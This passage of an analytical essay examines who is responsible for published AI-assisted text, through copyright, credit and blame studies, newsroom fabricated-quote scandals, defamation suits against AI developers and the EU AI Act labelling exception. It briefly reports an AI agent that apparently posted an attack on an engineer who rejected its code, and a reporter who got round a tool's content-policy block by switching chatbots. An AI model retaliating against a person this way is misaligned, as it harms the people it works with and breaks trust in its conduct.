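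Under the Office's approach, the economist would hold copyright in any of her own phrases that survived from the notes and, if her changes were creative enough, in the nine sentences she rewrote. Copyright does not cover her thesis, because it is an idea, and picking the third of four drafts gives her no copyright in the text. A rival candidate could reprint most of the other thirty-six sentences without infringing her copyright.

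This does not refute the senior-author argument, because copyright law probably would not treat Smith as an author either. Most American courts require a joint author to contribute protectable expression, and Smith contributed a thesis, a structure and comments. Lawyers and journal editors mean different things by "author". Copyright law determines who may stop others from copying a text, while journal editors want to know whose work it was and who will defend it.

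### Less credit, the same blame

Being an author is also different from deserving praise. The argument that Klenk attributes to Porsdam Mann and colleagues appeared in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. One of its co-authors quoted the central passage on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2023). On traditional theories of blame, recklessness or negligence is enough to make someone responsible for a bad outcome they did not intend. Credit for a good outcome requires effort, talent or sacrifice. The asymmetry arises because a language model reduces the effort and skill needed to write a good text, so its user has to do more to earn credit, but using a model does not excuse carelessness.

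The thesis is compatible with the argument about Jones, because people can earn credit for talent as well as effort. Jones may need considerable expertise to see that a draft misstates the literature, and she can earn credit for using that expertise. The asymmetry mostly affects people who do little. Under the senior-author argument, a signer who skips the checking is not an author. The thesis adds that she can still be to blame for the errors, because blame requires only that she was careless with a text she chose to publish.

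Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public thinks this way. Between July and September 2023 they surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each participant read one of six versions of a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin produced the post with a standard language model, with a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing, or by hand with information from the internet, and the post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

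The table gives the differences between average ratings, in points, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant. A programming error spoiled the no-AI condition in Singapore.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised model compared with standard model | Blame: standard model compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* |
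| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data |

In all three countries where the comparison was made, participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for using no AI, as the thesis predicts. Blame did not change significantly in the United States or China. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI, which the thesis does not predict, since it holds that the standard for blame stays the same. Participants in every country gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, but they did so even when Robin had used no AI, and Earp and colleagues warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be comparable.

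The result for the personalised model is harder to explain. Robin did no more work on the post than with a standard model, yet participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore gave Robin significantly more credit. In the three countries with a comparison, the rating was not significantly below the one for writing by hand. Perhaps people gave credit for the years of writing used to train the model, or felt that text in Robin's style was more Robin's own. The experiment does not test Jones's case, because Robin only skims the text and does not direct it through several revisions or check its sources.

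Earp and colleagues also argue that if people expect less credit but just as much blame when they use AI, they have a reason not to use it or not to admit using it.

### Who feels like the author

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found people leaving AI out when they named an author. In the first study, 30 native English speakers produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, and the language model GPT-3 supplied the text for the others. Participants could change up to 30 words of one card, chose another from three versions, and had to accept the last as it was. They then uploaded the cards to a website, filled in the author field, and rated on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

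Participants mostly attributed the generated cards to the AI. They felt no significantly greater ownership when they edited or chose a card than when they accepted a finished one, and choosing among three did not even make them feel more in control. Yet for each kind of generated card, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people who use generated text don't regard themselves as its authors but don't credit the AI in public either.

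The second study, with 96 people, suggests that some of this failure to credit the AI came from the form, because an empty author box seems to lead people to type their own name. Each participant received two postcards and was told that an AI had written one and a person named Sasha the other, though a model had produced both. This time the author field was a menu that included the AI and Sasha, which seems to have reminded participants that they had help to declare. More than 70 per cent credited the AI, and 82 per cent credited Sasha. Participants felt somewhat more ownership of the card they believed an AI had written, and several explained that AI is a tool, like a word processor.

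Neither study involved much direction. The researchers had written the prompt and generated the cards in advance, and the participants had not been on the trip. The findings count against the idea that light editing or picking a draft, which is roughly what the economist did with most of her sentences, makes people feel like authors. They provide little evidence about someone who brings her own thesis. Research on programming is more relevant to that case. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), a study of people who build software by describing what they want to a model, participants attributed ownership to whoever had defined the intent and guided the process, regardless of who had produced the code. Hurshman and colleagues think about Jones in the same way.

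Other programmers were less sure. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), half of the 26 participants who worked without AI claimed sole authorship of their code, compared with two of the 29 who used ChatGPT. Eleven of those 29 described ChatGPT as a co-author or the primary author. On average, the ChatGPT group regarded 45 per cent of the code they submitted as their own, while the group without AI regarded 81 per cent as theirs.

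Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026), in *Whose Code Is It?*, distinguished several feelings that are often grouped together as "ownership". Each of their 30 participants programmed with assistants at three levels of autonomy, from minimal help to complete code. As the AI contributed more, participants felt less that they possessed the code, felt less responsible for it, and were less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers. Their sense that the code reflected who they were held steady under moderate help, then fell sharply when the AI wrote everything. But their willingness to accept accountability for a working system, and to be open about how they had made it, stayed about the same at every level.

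So these developers did not need to feel like authors to agree to answer for the code. That fits the journals' rule for signers better than it fits the senior-author view, on which authorship and accountability go together. But this is evidence about what people say before anything has gone wrong. Camargo asks whether developers would attribute code the same way after a successful delivery and after a failure, and notes that existing studies do not answer this.

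### A proof that its signers did not find

Jones supplies an idea and the model writes it up. Those roles were nearly reversed in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a paper that the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams published in October 2026. It gives methods for solving two classic problems faster than many specialists had thought possible. One problem, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the list's length, and the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. The gains are tiny in practice, but for decades researchers had built a theory of which problems are hard partly on the assumption that no such gain existed.

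The paper's first page describes who did what. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it. They derived further consequences and made the presentation accessible. Claude also verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically. The two signers "take full responsibility for this paper".

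They did much more than polish the proof they received. It contained reinvented parts that could have been cited, lacked many references and was readable only by specialists. It also established only a randomised algorithm, which makes some of its choices by chance, and they replaced this with a deterministic one. They also extended the method to a related problem about answering questions on a large collection of sets.

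This case fits Hurshman and colleagues' standard awkwardly. Smith and Jones qualify as authors because they conceived the work and supervised someone else's draft. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not conceive the central result, but they rewrote the argument, added results of their own and can explain every step. If this makes them authors, as it seems to, then conceiving the main idea is no more necessary than writing the words. They also seem to deserve credit by the standard of the asymmetry, since the revision took expertise that few people have. They do not, and cannot, take credit for finding the algorithm.

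The algorithm seems to owe something to earlier human work as well as to Claude. The two had already tried similar approaches with other mathematical identities, without success. Vassilevska Williams and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had worked on nearly the same approach, and Akmal's notes on the failed attempts date from 2023. After the paper appeared, Vassilevska Williams gave those notes and two published papers to two commercially available Claude models and asked them to refute a set of related conjectures. Each model did so in under half an hour, and with a second prompt each got most of the rest of the way to the 3SUM result. Without the notes, neither model refuted the conjectures in three attempts. These are only a few runs, but they suggest that the approach in the notes made the difference. Vassilevska Williams thinks credit for such discoveries now belongs to a whole field,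 because a model draws on everyone's ideas at once without a record of whose they were.

If Vassilevska Williams had sent those prompts before Anthropic's proof arrived, her case would have been much closer to Jones's, with a person supplying the approach and a model carrying it out. The published algorithm might have been almost the same, and a reader could not have told from the mathematics whether the prompts came before or after the proof.

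## The view that publishers and AI developers share the responsibility

The journals' rule and the argument about Professor Jones both focus on the person who signs. By the time she signs, other people's decisions have already affected the text. A company has trained and sold a model that sometimes makes up precise figures, and a newspaper has decided how many editors to employ and what they should check. On the view that these organisations share the responsibility, they answer for their own decisions and cannot leave that to the signer.

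### Too little blame and too much

People ordinarily blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have known how it would behave and could have controlled it. The manufacturer of a faulty lift meets this condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame either of them in such cases, and he called the result a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.

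The argument fits the origin of the 23 per cent figure quite well, because neither the economist nor anyone at the company that trained the model could have foreseen that number. It fits publication much less well. A learning machine that acts by itself may do harm before anyone can intervene, whereas a draft is published only after somebody approves it. A gap in responsibility arises only where the signer could not have found the error by checking, for example because a model summarised thousands of documents that no person has time to read.

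In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This can protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems they were using had also contributed.

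An editor who has to approve forty AI-drafted stories a day, with four minutes for each, would be in this position, but a columnist who chooses the tool, sets the schedule and has the sources open would not, whether or not she checks them. Elish's idea therefore excuses a signer only to the extent that someone else controlled the conditions for checking.

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, divide responsibility for AI output among four groups. Developers choose the training data and safeguards, institutions such as news organisations set policies and train staff, users write the prompts, and societies make the norms and laws. They deny that this dilutes responsibility, because each group answers for the influence it has. In one example, a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and presents the result as an objective synthesis of the evidence.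 The user is responsible for the loaded request and for not checking the answer. The developer is also responsible if the model readily complies and fabricates references, as is an institution that lets such text influence important decisions without verifying it.

Writing about interpretation in the humanities, Jing (2026) argues in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* that readers should be able to tell which people or institutions are responsible for which judgements, ask them for reasons, and know what would lead them to revise or withdraw a conclusion. Applied to a newspaper, this would mean naming whoever controls review, whoever decides to publish and whoever can withdraw the text, each as responsible for that part, whereas a byline names only the writer.

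### Invented quotes at Mediahuis

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Belgian daily *De Standaard* and the Dutch daily *NRC*, then ran the Irish business of Mediahuis, the Belgian group that owns *NRC* and the *Irish Independent*. In 2025 Mediahuis made him its "Journalism and Society" fellow, a post that included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. According to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026), 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since October 2025 contained fake quotes.

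The journalist had used ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and Google's Notebook to summarise long reports, and had written from the summaries without going back to the originals. Desmarais reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that he said the models produce "irresistible quotes" that tempt a writer to use them. He also said that he should have presented some of the words as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation. The tools were not the only source of the error, because he had put quotation marks around sentences he had not seen in any report.

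The posts appeared on two Mediahuis websites, and nobody checked the quotes against their sources before publication, or at least nobody stopped the posts. Vandermeersch had learned months earlier that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotes. He did not correct the articles, although he says he then used AI less.

People outside the editorial process found the rest. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, became suspicious of Vandermeersch's write-up of an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* about the future of journalism. It quoted eight people, and van den Bos could not find their words in the issue or anywhere else. *NRC* then published an analysis of all 53 pieces, in which it counted dozens of quotes that were missing from the cited sources. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements there.

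Mediahuis temporarily suspended Vandermeersch in March 2026. The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* quotes the group's chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, as saying that its strict rules requiring diligence, human oversight and transparency had not been followed. Ysebaert did not say whose job it had been to apply the rules to a former chief executive, and announced no other sanction. Still, *NRC*, which belongs to Mediahuis, exposed what another part of the group had published.

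### A retraction at Ars Technica

The other case began on 13 February 2026, when the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. An AI agent had apparently written and posted an attack on Shambaugh after he rejected its code. The article, by the AI reporter Benj Edwards and the gaming editor Kyle Orland, attributed quotes to Shambaugh that he had never said, and he pointed this out.

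Edwards had been ill with COVID and was working from bed. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports his account of what happened. He tried to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's blog post with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code, but it didn't work because the post's description of harassment conflicted with the tool's content policy. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and put it in the article as a quotation without checking it against the post.

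Edwards said that he and Orland had written the article themselves, so a ban on AI-written articles would not have prevented the error. The site already had a policy close to such a ban. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), which replaced the article on 15 February, explained that the site allows AI-generated material only when it is labelled and presented for demonstration. The policy covered the fabricated quotes, but it could work only if somebody noticed that they were fabricated. Neither the writers nor an editor compared the quotes with a public blog post, which would have taken a few minutes.

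Edwards asked for the article to come down, took "full responsibility" on Bluesky and said that Orland had no role in the error. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised and said that a review of recent work had found no further problems. Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. The site promised readers a guide to its use of AI and declined to comment on personnel. Neither Dupré nor TheWrap reports a sanction against Orland or any editor. Under arXiv's rule, as Dietterich stated it, every signer takes full responsibility, so Orland would have faced the same penalty as Edwards.

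The sanctions do not match the seriousness of the lapses very well. Edwards lost his job over one article, which he had asked the site to remove. Mediahuis initially suspended, only temporarily, a man who had published invented quotes in 15 posts and had known about some of them for months. Rank may explain the difference, but two cases at two companies are too few to show that.

Neither man was simply a crumple zone, because both could have opened the source and knew that chatbots make things up. But Elish's idea helps show what the apologies leave out. Edwards counted even the decision to work with a fever among his own mistakes. Fisher and Ysebaert both cited written rules that the writer had broken, but a rule mainly determines who gets blamed if nobody checks whether it is being followed until something goes wrong.

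### The employer's motives and the chatbot's fault

The columnist Fintan O'Toole, who had known Vandermeersch's work in Ireland, suspected a commercial explanation in The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026), based on Vandermeersch's years as a newspaper executive. O'Toole described the project of "exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms" as a search for ways to cut jobs and increase profits. O'Toole's rule for journalists is not to use AI at all.

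This is a suspicion, and O'Toole gives no evidence that Mediahuis wanted the newsletter written faster or more cheaply. Vandermeersch says he was enthusiastic about the tools and wanted to experiment. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of the industry. Publishers that use AI to cut staff will have fewer people to check quotes against sources, and managers, not reporters, can answer for that decision.

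*Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* essay by one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, quotes O'Toole with approval and criticises publishers for believing technology companies that offer to help journalism. But it is firmer about the writer's fault. Vandermeersch had attributed a remark about "immersive knowledge" to the commentator and claimed it was a paraphrase. The commentator searched for the remark and found that there had been nothing to paraphrase. The essay concludes that there is little accountability in blaming a chatbot.

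O'Toole and the commentator can both be right. Mediahuis can explain its staffing and its checks, and Vandermeersch can explain why he trusted a summary. A chatbot cannot give that kind of explanation, so a writer who blames one leaves the misquoted person with nobody to question.

### Who can be sued

Suppose the model had also written that a privately owned water company falsified its meter readings, and the newspaper had printed this in the economist's commentary. The company could sue both the economist and the newspaper, even though a machine composed the sentence. Under the common law, a person who repeats a libel is as liable as the one who started it.

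In the United States the company would also have to prove fault. If it counted as a private party, it would usually only have to show negligence, and printing a specific accusation from a chatbot without looking for any evidence looks negligent. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Four years later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson*, it held that failing to investigate is not reckless unless the publisher had serious doubts about the truth, so a signer of curated text who trusted the model completely may be safer than one who doubted it and published anyway.

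Claims against developers are less settled. The main decisions of 2025 and 2026 all concern text that an AI system showed to its own users, not text that somebody took from a model and published.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought the best known of these cases. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link he had given it. After further prompts, it described a different, nonexistent lawsuit that accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claims were untrue and never published them, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

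In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit. Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT can produce false information. Walters had also failed to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Dori (2025) notes in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* that the court cited expert evidence that Riehl's prompting and his choice to ignore the warnings had contributed to the false output.

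In the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters's side argued that the warnings show OpenAI knew its product would spread falsehoods, and compared it to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by admitting that the story may not be true. Cason thought this reasoning would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the suit is so weak that little can be learned from it, but points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, this kind of litigation is over. Goldman also observes that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it.

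The reasoning about warnings does not apply to a newspaper. Riehl saw the warnings, but someone reading the economist's commentary would see an ordinary article with a byline. By publishing the sentence, the economist would have removed the context that protected OpenAI.

Google has had less success in court than OpenAI. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026, Adams (2026), the Delaware judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. Google relied on the Walters decision, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after collecting evidence, whereas nothing before her established what warnings Google's users had seen. Starbuck also says that he complained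 to Google in posts on X in 2023 and 2024, and in two letters to its legal department in the two weeks before the first of the 22 statements appeared. Walters, by contrast, had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that its output would probably be false.

The ruling does not make Google liable. At this stage Starbuck only had to show that he might succeed, and some of his allegations rest on what Google's chatbot generated about itself, including the claim that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes Adams calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", but she decided the motion on ordinary precedents. One of these, especially relevant to shared responsibility, requires a public figure who sues an organisation to prove actual malice in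 the particular people responsible for the publication. If nobody at a company or a newspaper read a sentence, it may be hard to find anyone there who doubted it.

The Munich regional court went further in May 2026, when it issued a preliminary injunction over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. People who searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme saw a summary that described the publisher as known for disreputable business practices. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the judges treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google controls the system and because some of the claims appeared in none of the pages the summary cited. They did not accept the "AI-generated" label as a defence. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. Richard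 Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the company said it would appeal.

The judges' reasoning is close to Matthias's. The injured company would have nobody to sue if no cited page contained the false claim and Google were merely an intermediary, so the judges assigned responsibility to the party that controlled the system. But Google both developed the model and published the summary. When a person publishes a model's sentence under her own name in a newspaper, an injured company can sue her and the newspaper, so a court has less of a responsibility gap to close.

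Procedural disputes have delayed other claims. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, though no such lawsuit had existed. The company sued Google in March 2025. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had moved it to federal court too late, and the Taiwanese outlet yam News had found no ruling on the merits by mid-November. This case would be a better test than Walters's suit because the company claims real losses from readers who believed the text.

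### What the terms of service pass on

Developers' contracts shift responsibility towards users. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals outside Europe made users responsible for ensuring that their content was legal, and required them to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms capped OpenAI's liability to a user at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous year. Business customers also had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brought a claim over the customers' use of the service.

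But a contract binds only the parties to it. The water company never agreed to these terms, so the terms could not stop it from suing OpenAI, although OpenAI might then try to recover its costs from a newspaper with a business account. The terms matter more when the injured person is also a customer. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes the case of Jeffery Battle, a technologist who sued Microsoft for $25 million after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. At Microsoft's request, the court sent the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure that depends on an agreement between the parties. The public is less likely to learn who was responsible from an arbitration than from a court case.

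### Whether sharing dilutes responsibility

Sharing responsibility increases accountability when each party has a different question to answer. Vandermeersch has to explain why he did not open the reports he quoted, and Mediahuis has to explain who was supposed to read a newsletter on its own sites. A good answer from either would not excuse the other. Sharing reduces accountability when several parties face the same question and each can pass it to the next. For example, the publisher cites its policy, the writer blames the tool, and the developer points to its warning.

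How finely a scheme divides responsibility matters. Germani and Spitale's developers, institutions and users can each be asked about particular choices. Their fourth group, societies, is much less useful to somebody with a complaint, since nobody can demand reasons from a society or dismiss it. Jing's requirement that readers can find out who will revise or withdraw a judgement protects better against diluted responsibility, because it gives readers someone to contact.

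In the newspaper version of the water commentary, the economist has to explain why she relied on a figure that was not in her notes. Part of the explanation is her prompt, which gave the model a conclusion and left it to find some of the evidence. Germani and Spitale would call this treating the model as an authority on the subject. The newspaper is responsible for whether anyone reviewed the piece, whether it ran and whether a correction follows. It had control over those decisions, which is roughly what European law means by editorial responsibility. An opinion editor who asked contributors for the source of every statistic would have caught the error with a one-line email. If the newspaper has no such editor, its managers have to defend that choice.

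The developer is responsible for how often its models produce made-up statistics, whether its product flags figures that have no source, and how clearly it warns people. It can't be responsible for the 23 per cent figure itself, because nobody there saw the sentence or can print a correction. Its share doesn't reduce the economist's, since the developer had warned her to check.

The candidate's open letter to voters has no editor unless her campaign appoints one. She decides whether anyone reviews it, when it goes out and whether to correct it, so she also has to answer the questions a publisher would.

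## The view that editorial responsibility can replace an AI label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a label on AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The label is not required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that meets both conditions does not have to tell readers that a language model drafted an article.

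The exception is based on the idea that readers need to know who vouches for a text more than how it was produced. If a newspaper has checked the commentary on water charges, it can answer for every sentence, including those a model wrote. Text needs a warning if nobody has checked it or nobody takes responsibility for it.

The Act gives little detail on what these conditions mean. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain them with examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the national authorities that enforce it will probably follow them. A publisher that omits a required label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for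 small and medium-sized companies.

### Which texts the rule covers

A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. A company's intranet and a small, closed chat group do not count. The text must also aim to inform the public. For the European Commission, this includes communicating opinions as well as facts, so newspaper columns are covered. A matter is of public interest if it is relevant to society at large and merits public debate, whether locally or internationally. The list of topics includes politics, public services, health, the environment and consumer safety. It also covers parts of a lifestyle article that compare how diets affect a disease.

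The labelling rule depends on the date of publication, so a text that a model wrote in July 2026 and a newspaper printed in August needs a label unless the exception applies.

The duty to label falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that decides to use an AI system and how to use it. When a staff journalist drafts an article with a chatbot, the deployer is the media company, not the journalist. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label, nor do companies that only distribute text that someone else generated.

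### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, including at least a check of the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority. It also includes checking the facts and making sure that the sources are trustworthy.

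Correcting spelling and grammar, having an editorial policy, running the text through automated checks, and approving it after a cursory look do not qualify as review, although newsrooms might call them that. The table classifies some of the Commission's examples.

| Text | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision, which nobody reviewed | Yes | It informs readers about local politics |
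| AI summary of an article, under the control of the editor-in-chief and the responsibility of the newspaper's publisher | No | Both conditions are met |
| Storm warning that AI generated for a weather institute's social media page, without review | Yes | It concerns public safety |
| Public safety warning that an official approved and a public agency answers for | No | Both conditions are met |
| AI articles that another AI system reviewed, after which a person checked the grammar | Yes | The human check was superficial |
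| AI-altered post on an academic blog, after internal peer review, with a research centre responsible | No | Both conditions are met |
| Self-published AI book on climate change, with no competent reviewer | Yes | Nobody examined the substance |
| AI fantasy novel | No | It does not aim to inform the public |
| News summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it | No | It is not published |

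The requirement of competence makes this test harder to meet. A sub-editor who knows nothing about water pricing can repair the economist's sentences but may not be able to judge whether a 23 per cent fall in consumption is plausible. The sub-editor could still ask for a source, which is often enough for a short commentary.

If an AI system substantively changes a text after an editor has approved it, the exception to labelling no longer applies, because the approval covers only the version the editor read. For example, a model that shortens an approved article might drop the word "may" from a sentence about a medical treatment, and readers would then see a claim that nobody had checked. An editor would have to review the new version to keep the exception.

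The word "substantively" allows for a late spelling correction. The Commission discusses a similar distinction under a separate duty for makers of AI systems to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. Under that duty, grammar correction and minor polishing count as standard editing, while summaries and rewriting that changes the meaning do not. Translation is harder to classify because it appears among the examples of standard editing, but the Commission also lists human-reviewed translation as benefiting from the exception to the label, which suggests that an unreviewed translation might need a label.

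### Naming who is responsible

The person or organisation with editorial responsibility is ultimately legally responsible for reviewing and publishing the text. It can be an individual, an editorial board or the company that owns the newspaper. The Commission expects publishers to make its identity and contact details public somewhere easy to find. A website's terms and conditions or a colophon (the notice giving the publisher's details) is sufficient. Readers can therefore find out whom to contact, but not who reviewed a particular article or whether a model drafted it.

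The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, turns these duties into procedures. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, accepted it as an adequate way to comply. Signing is voluntary and, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page of the same name, creates no obligations beyond the Act. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while everyone else has to show that their own methods are adequate.

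For text that needs a label, the code specifies the capital letters "AI" in a visible place, such as near the headline. The publisher may label only the passages that AI generated or altered. The EU also offers free icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified", because people in user tests found a label clearer when it included a word.

The code treats news organisations differently from others that rely on the exception. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies can apply their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. Other signatories, such as a charity or a bank with a blog, need a policy that names the person or organisation responsible, gives their role and contact details, and describes the staff and procedures for review. They do not have to keep a record of each review.

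About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) now lists 192 signatories to the part on labelling. They include the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi and several Greek news sites, but most are companies in other fields, such as consultancies and marketing agencies.

### The water commentary under the rule

Suppose the economist's city is in the EU and the local newspaper printed her commentary after 2 August 2026. The published commentary communicates an opinion on the price of water, a matter of local public interest much like the town council's decision in the Commission's example. The model composed thirty-six of its forty-five sentences, which goes far beyond standard editing. So the commentary needs a label unless the exception applies.

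It is less clear who has to attach the label. The newspaper did not choose to use a chatbot and may not know that the economist did. In the Commission's view, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, the deployer here is the economist if she was acting professionally, as she probably was when writing about water pricing. She would then have to label a page that the newspaper controls, which she can do only by telling the opinion editor what she did. The Commission encourages distributors to preserve labels, but this has no effect if the newspaper never receives one.

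She might argue that she reviewed the text herself, but her reading falls below the minimum because she did not check the 23 per cent figure or, apparently, any other fact that the model supplied. She does know the subject, and the guidelines do not require the reviewer to be a different person from the writer.

The outcome therefore depends on what the opinion editor does. If he only cuts the piece to length, corrects a comma and approves it, the exception does not apply. If he asks for the source of every statistic, he will find and remove the invented figure, and the newspaper can print the rest without a label. If he checks four statistics and overlooks the fifth, which is the invented one, the newspaper could probably print it without a label and still comply with Article 50(4). The exception requires a review, but the review does not have to catch every error, and the Commission does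 not explain how many claims a reviewer has to check.

The newspaper also has a duty of its own if its website uses AI to add a three-line summary after the editor has approved the commentary. It is then the deployer of that summary and must either review or label it.

### Why a name may be worth more than a label

Readers cannot tell from an "AI" label above the commentary that the 23 per cent figure is invented, because the label applies equally to thirty-five other sentences that may be sound. Knowing who published the commentary is more useful to anyone who wants an error corrected, because they can ask for the study behind the figure, demand a correction, and complain to a press regulator or go to court if the error has caused harm.

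Newspapers have also long published text without telling readers which paragraphs a sub-editor rewrote or which parts of a report came from a news agency. Readers rely on the newspaper to take responsibility for what it prints. Defenders of the exception can reasonably ask why a paragraph from a model should be treated differently once an editor has checked it.

The exception also gives the label a clearer meaning. If every article that involved a model carried the label, a thorough investigation with one AI-drafted paragraph would have the same notice as a machine-written summary that nobody had read. Under the exception, a label means that the publisher has not properly checked the text or that nobody has taken responsibility for it. Publishers also have a reason to pay for review, especially since labels tend to make readers trust a text less. Leaving established newsroom procedures alone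 also gives officials fewer occasions to interfere with the press.

This incentive works only if publishers who skip the review risk being caught. Otherwise, they can avoid the label by falsely claiming to have a competent reviewer.

### What readers cannot see

An unlabelled article might be the work of a journalist, of a model and a careful editor, or of a model whose text should have been labelled. In the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer says that readers generally have no way to know whether news or opinions come from a human or from AI. Under the exception for editorial responsibility, readers still cannot tell and have to trust the publisher.

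The European Commission's publicity could mislead readers. Its short notice of 10 June, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), announced that publishers must clearly label AI text on matters of public interest, without mentioning the exception. Someone who read only the notice would take an unlabelled article to be entirely human work. The July press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), did limit the duty to content without human review or editorial control.

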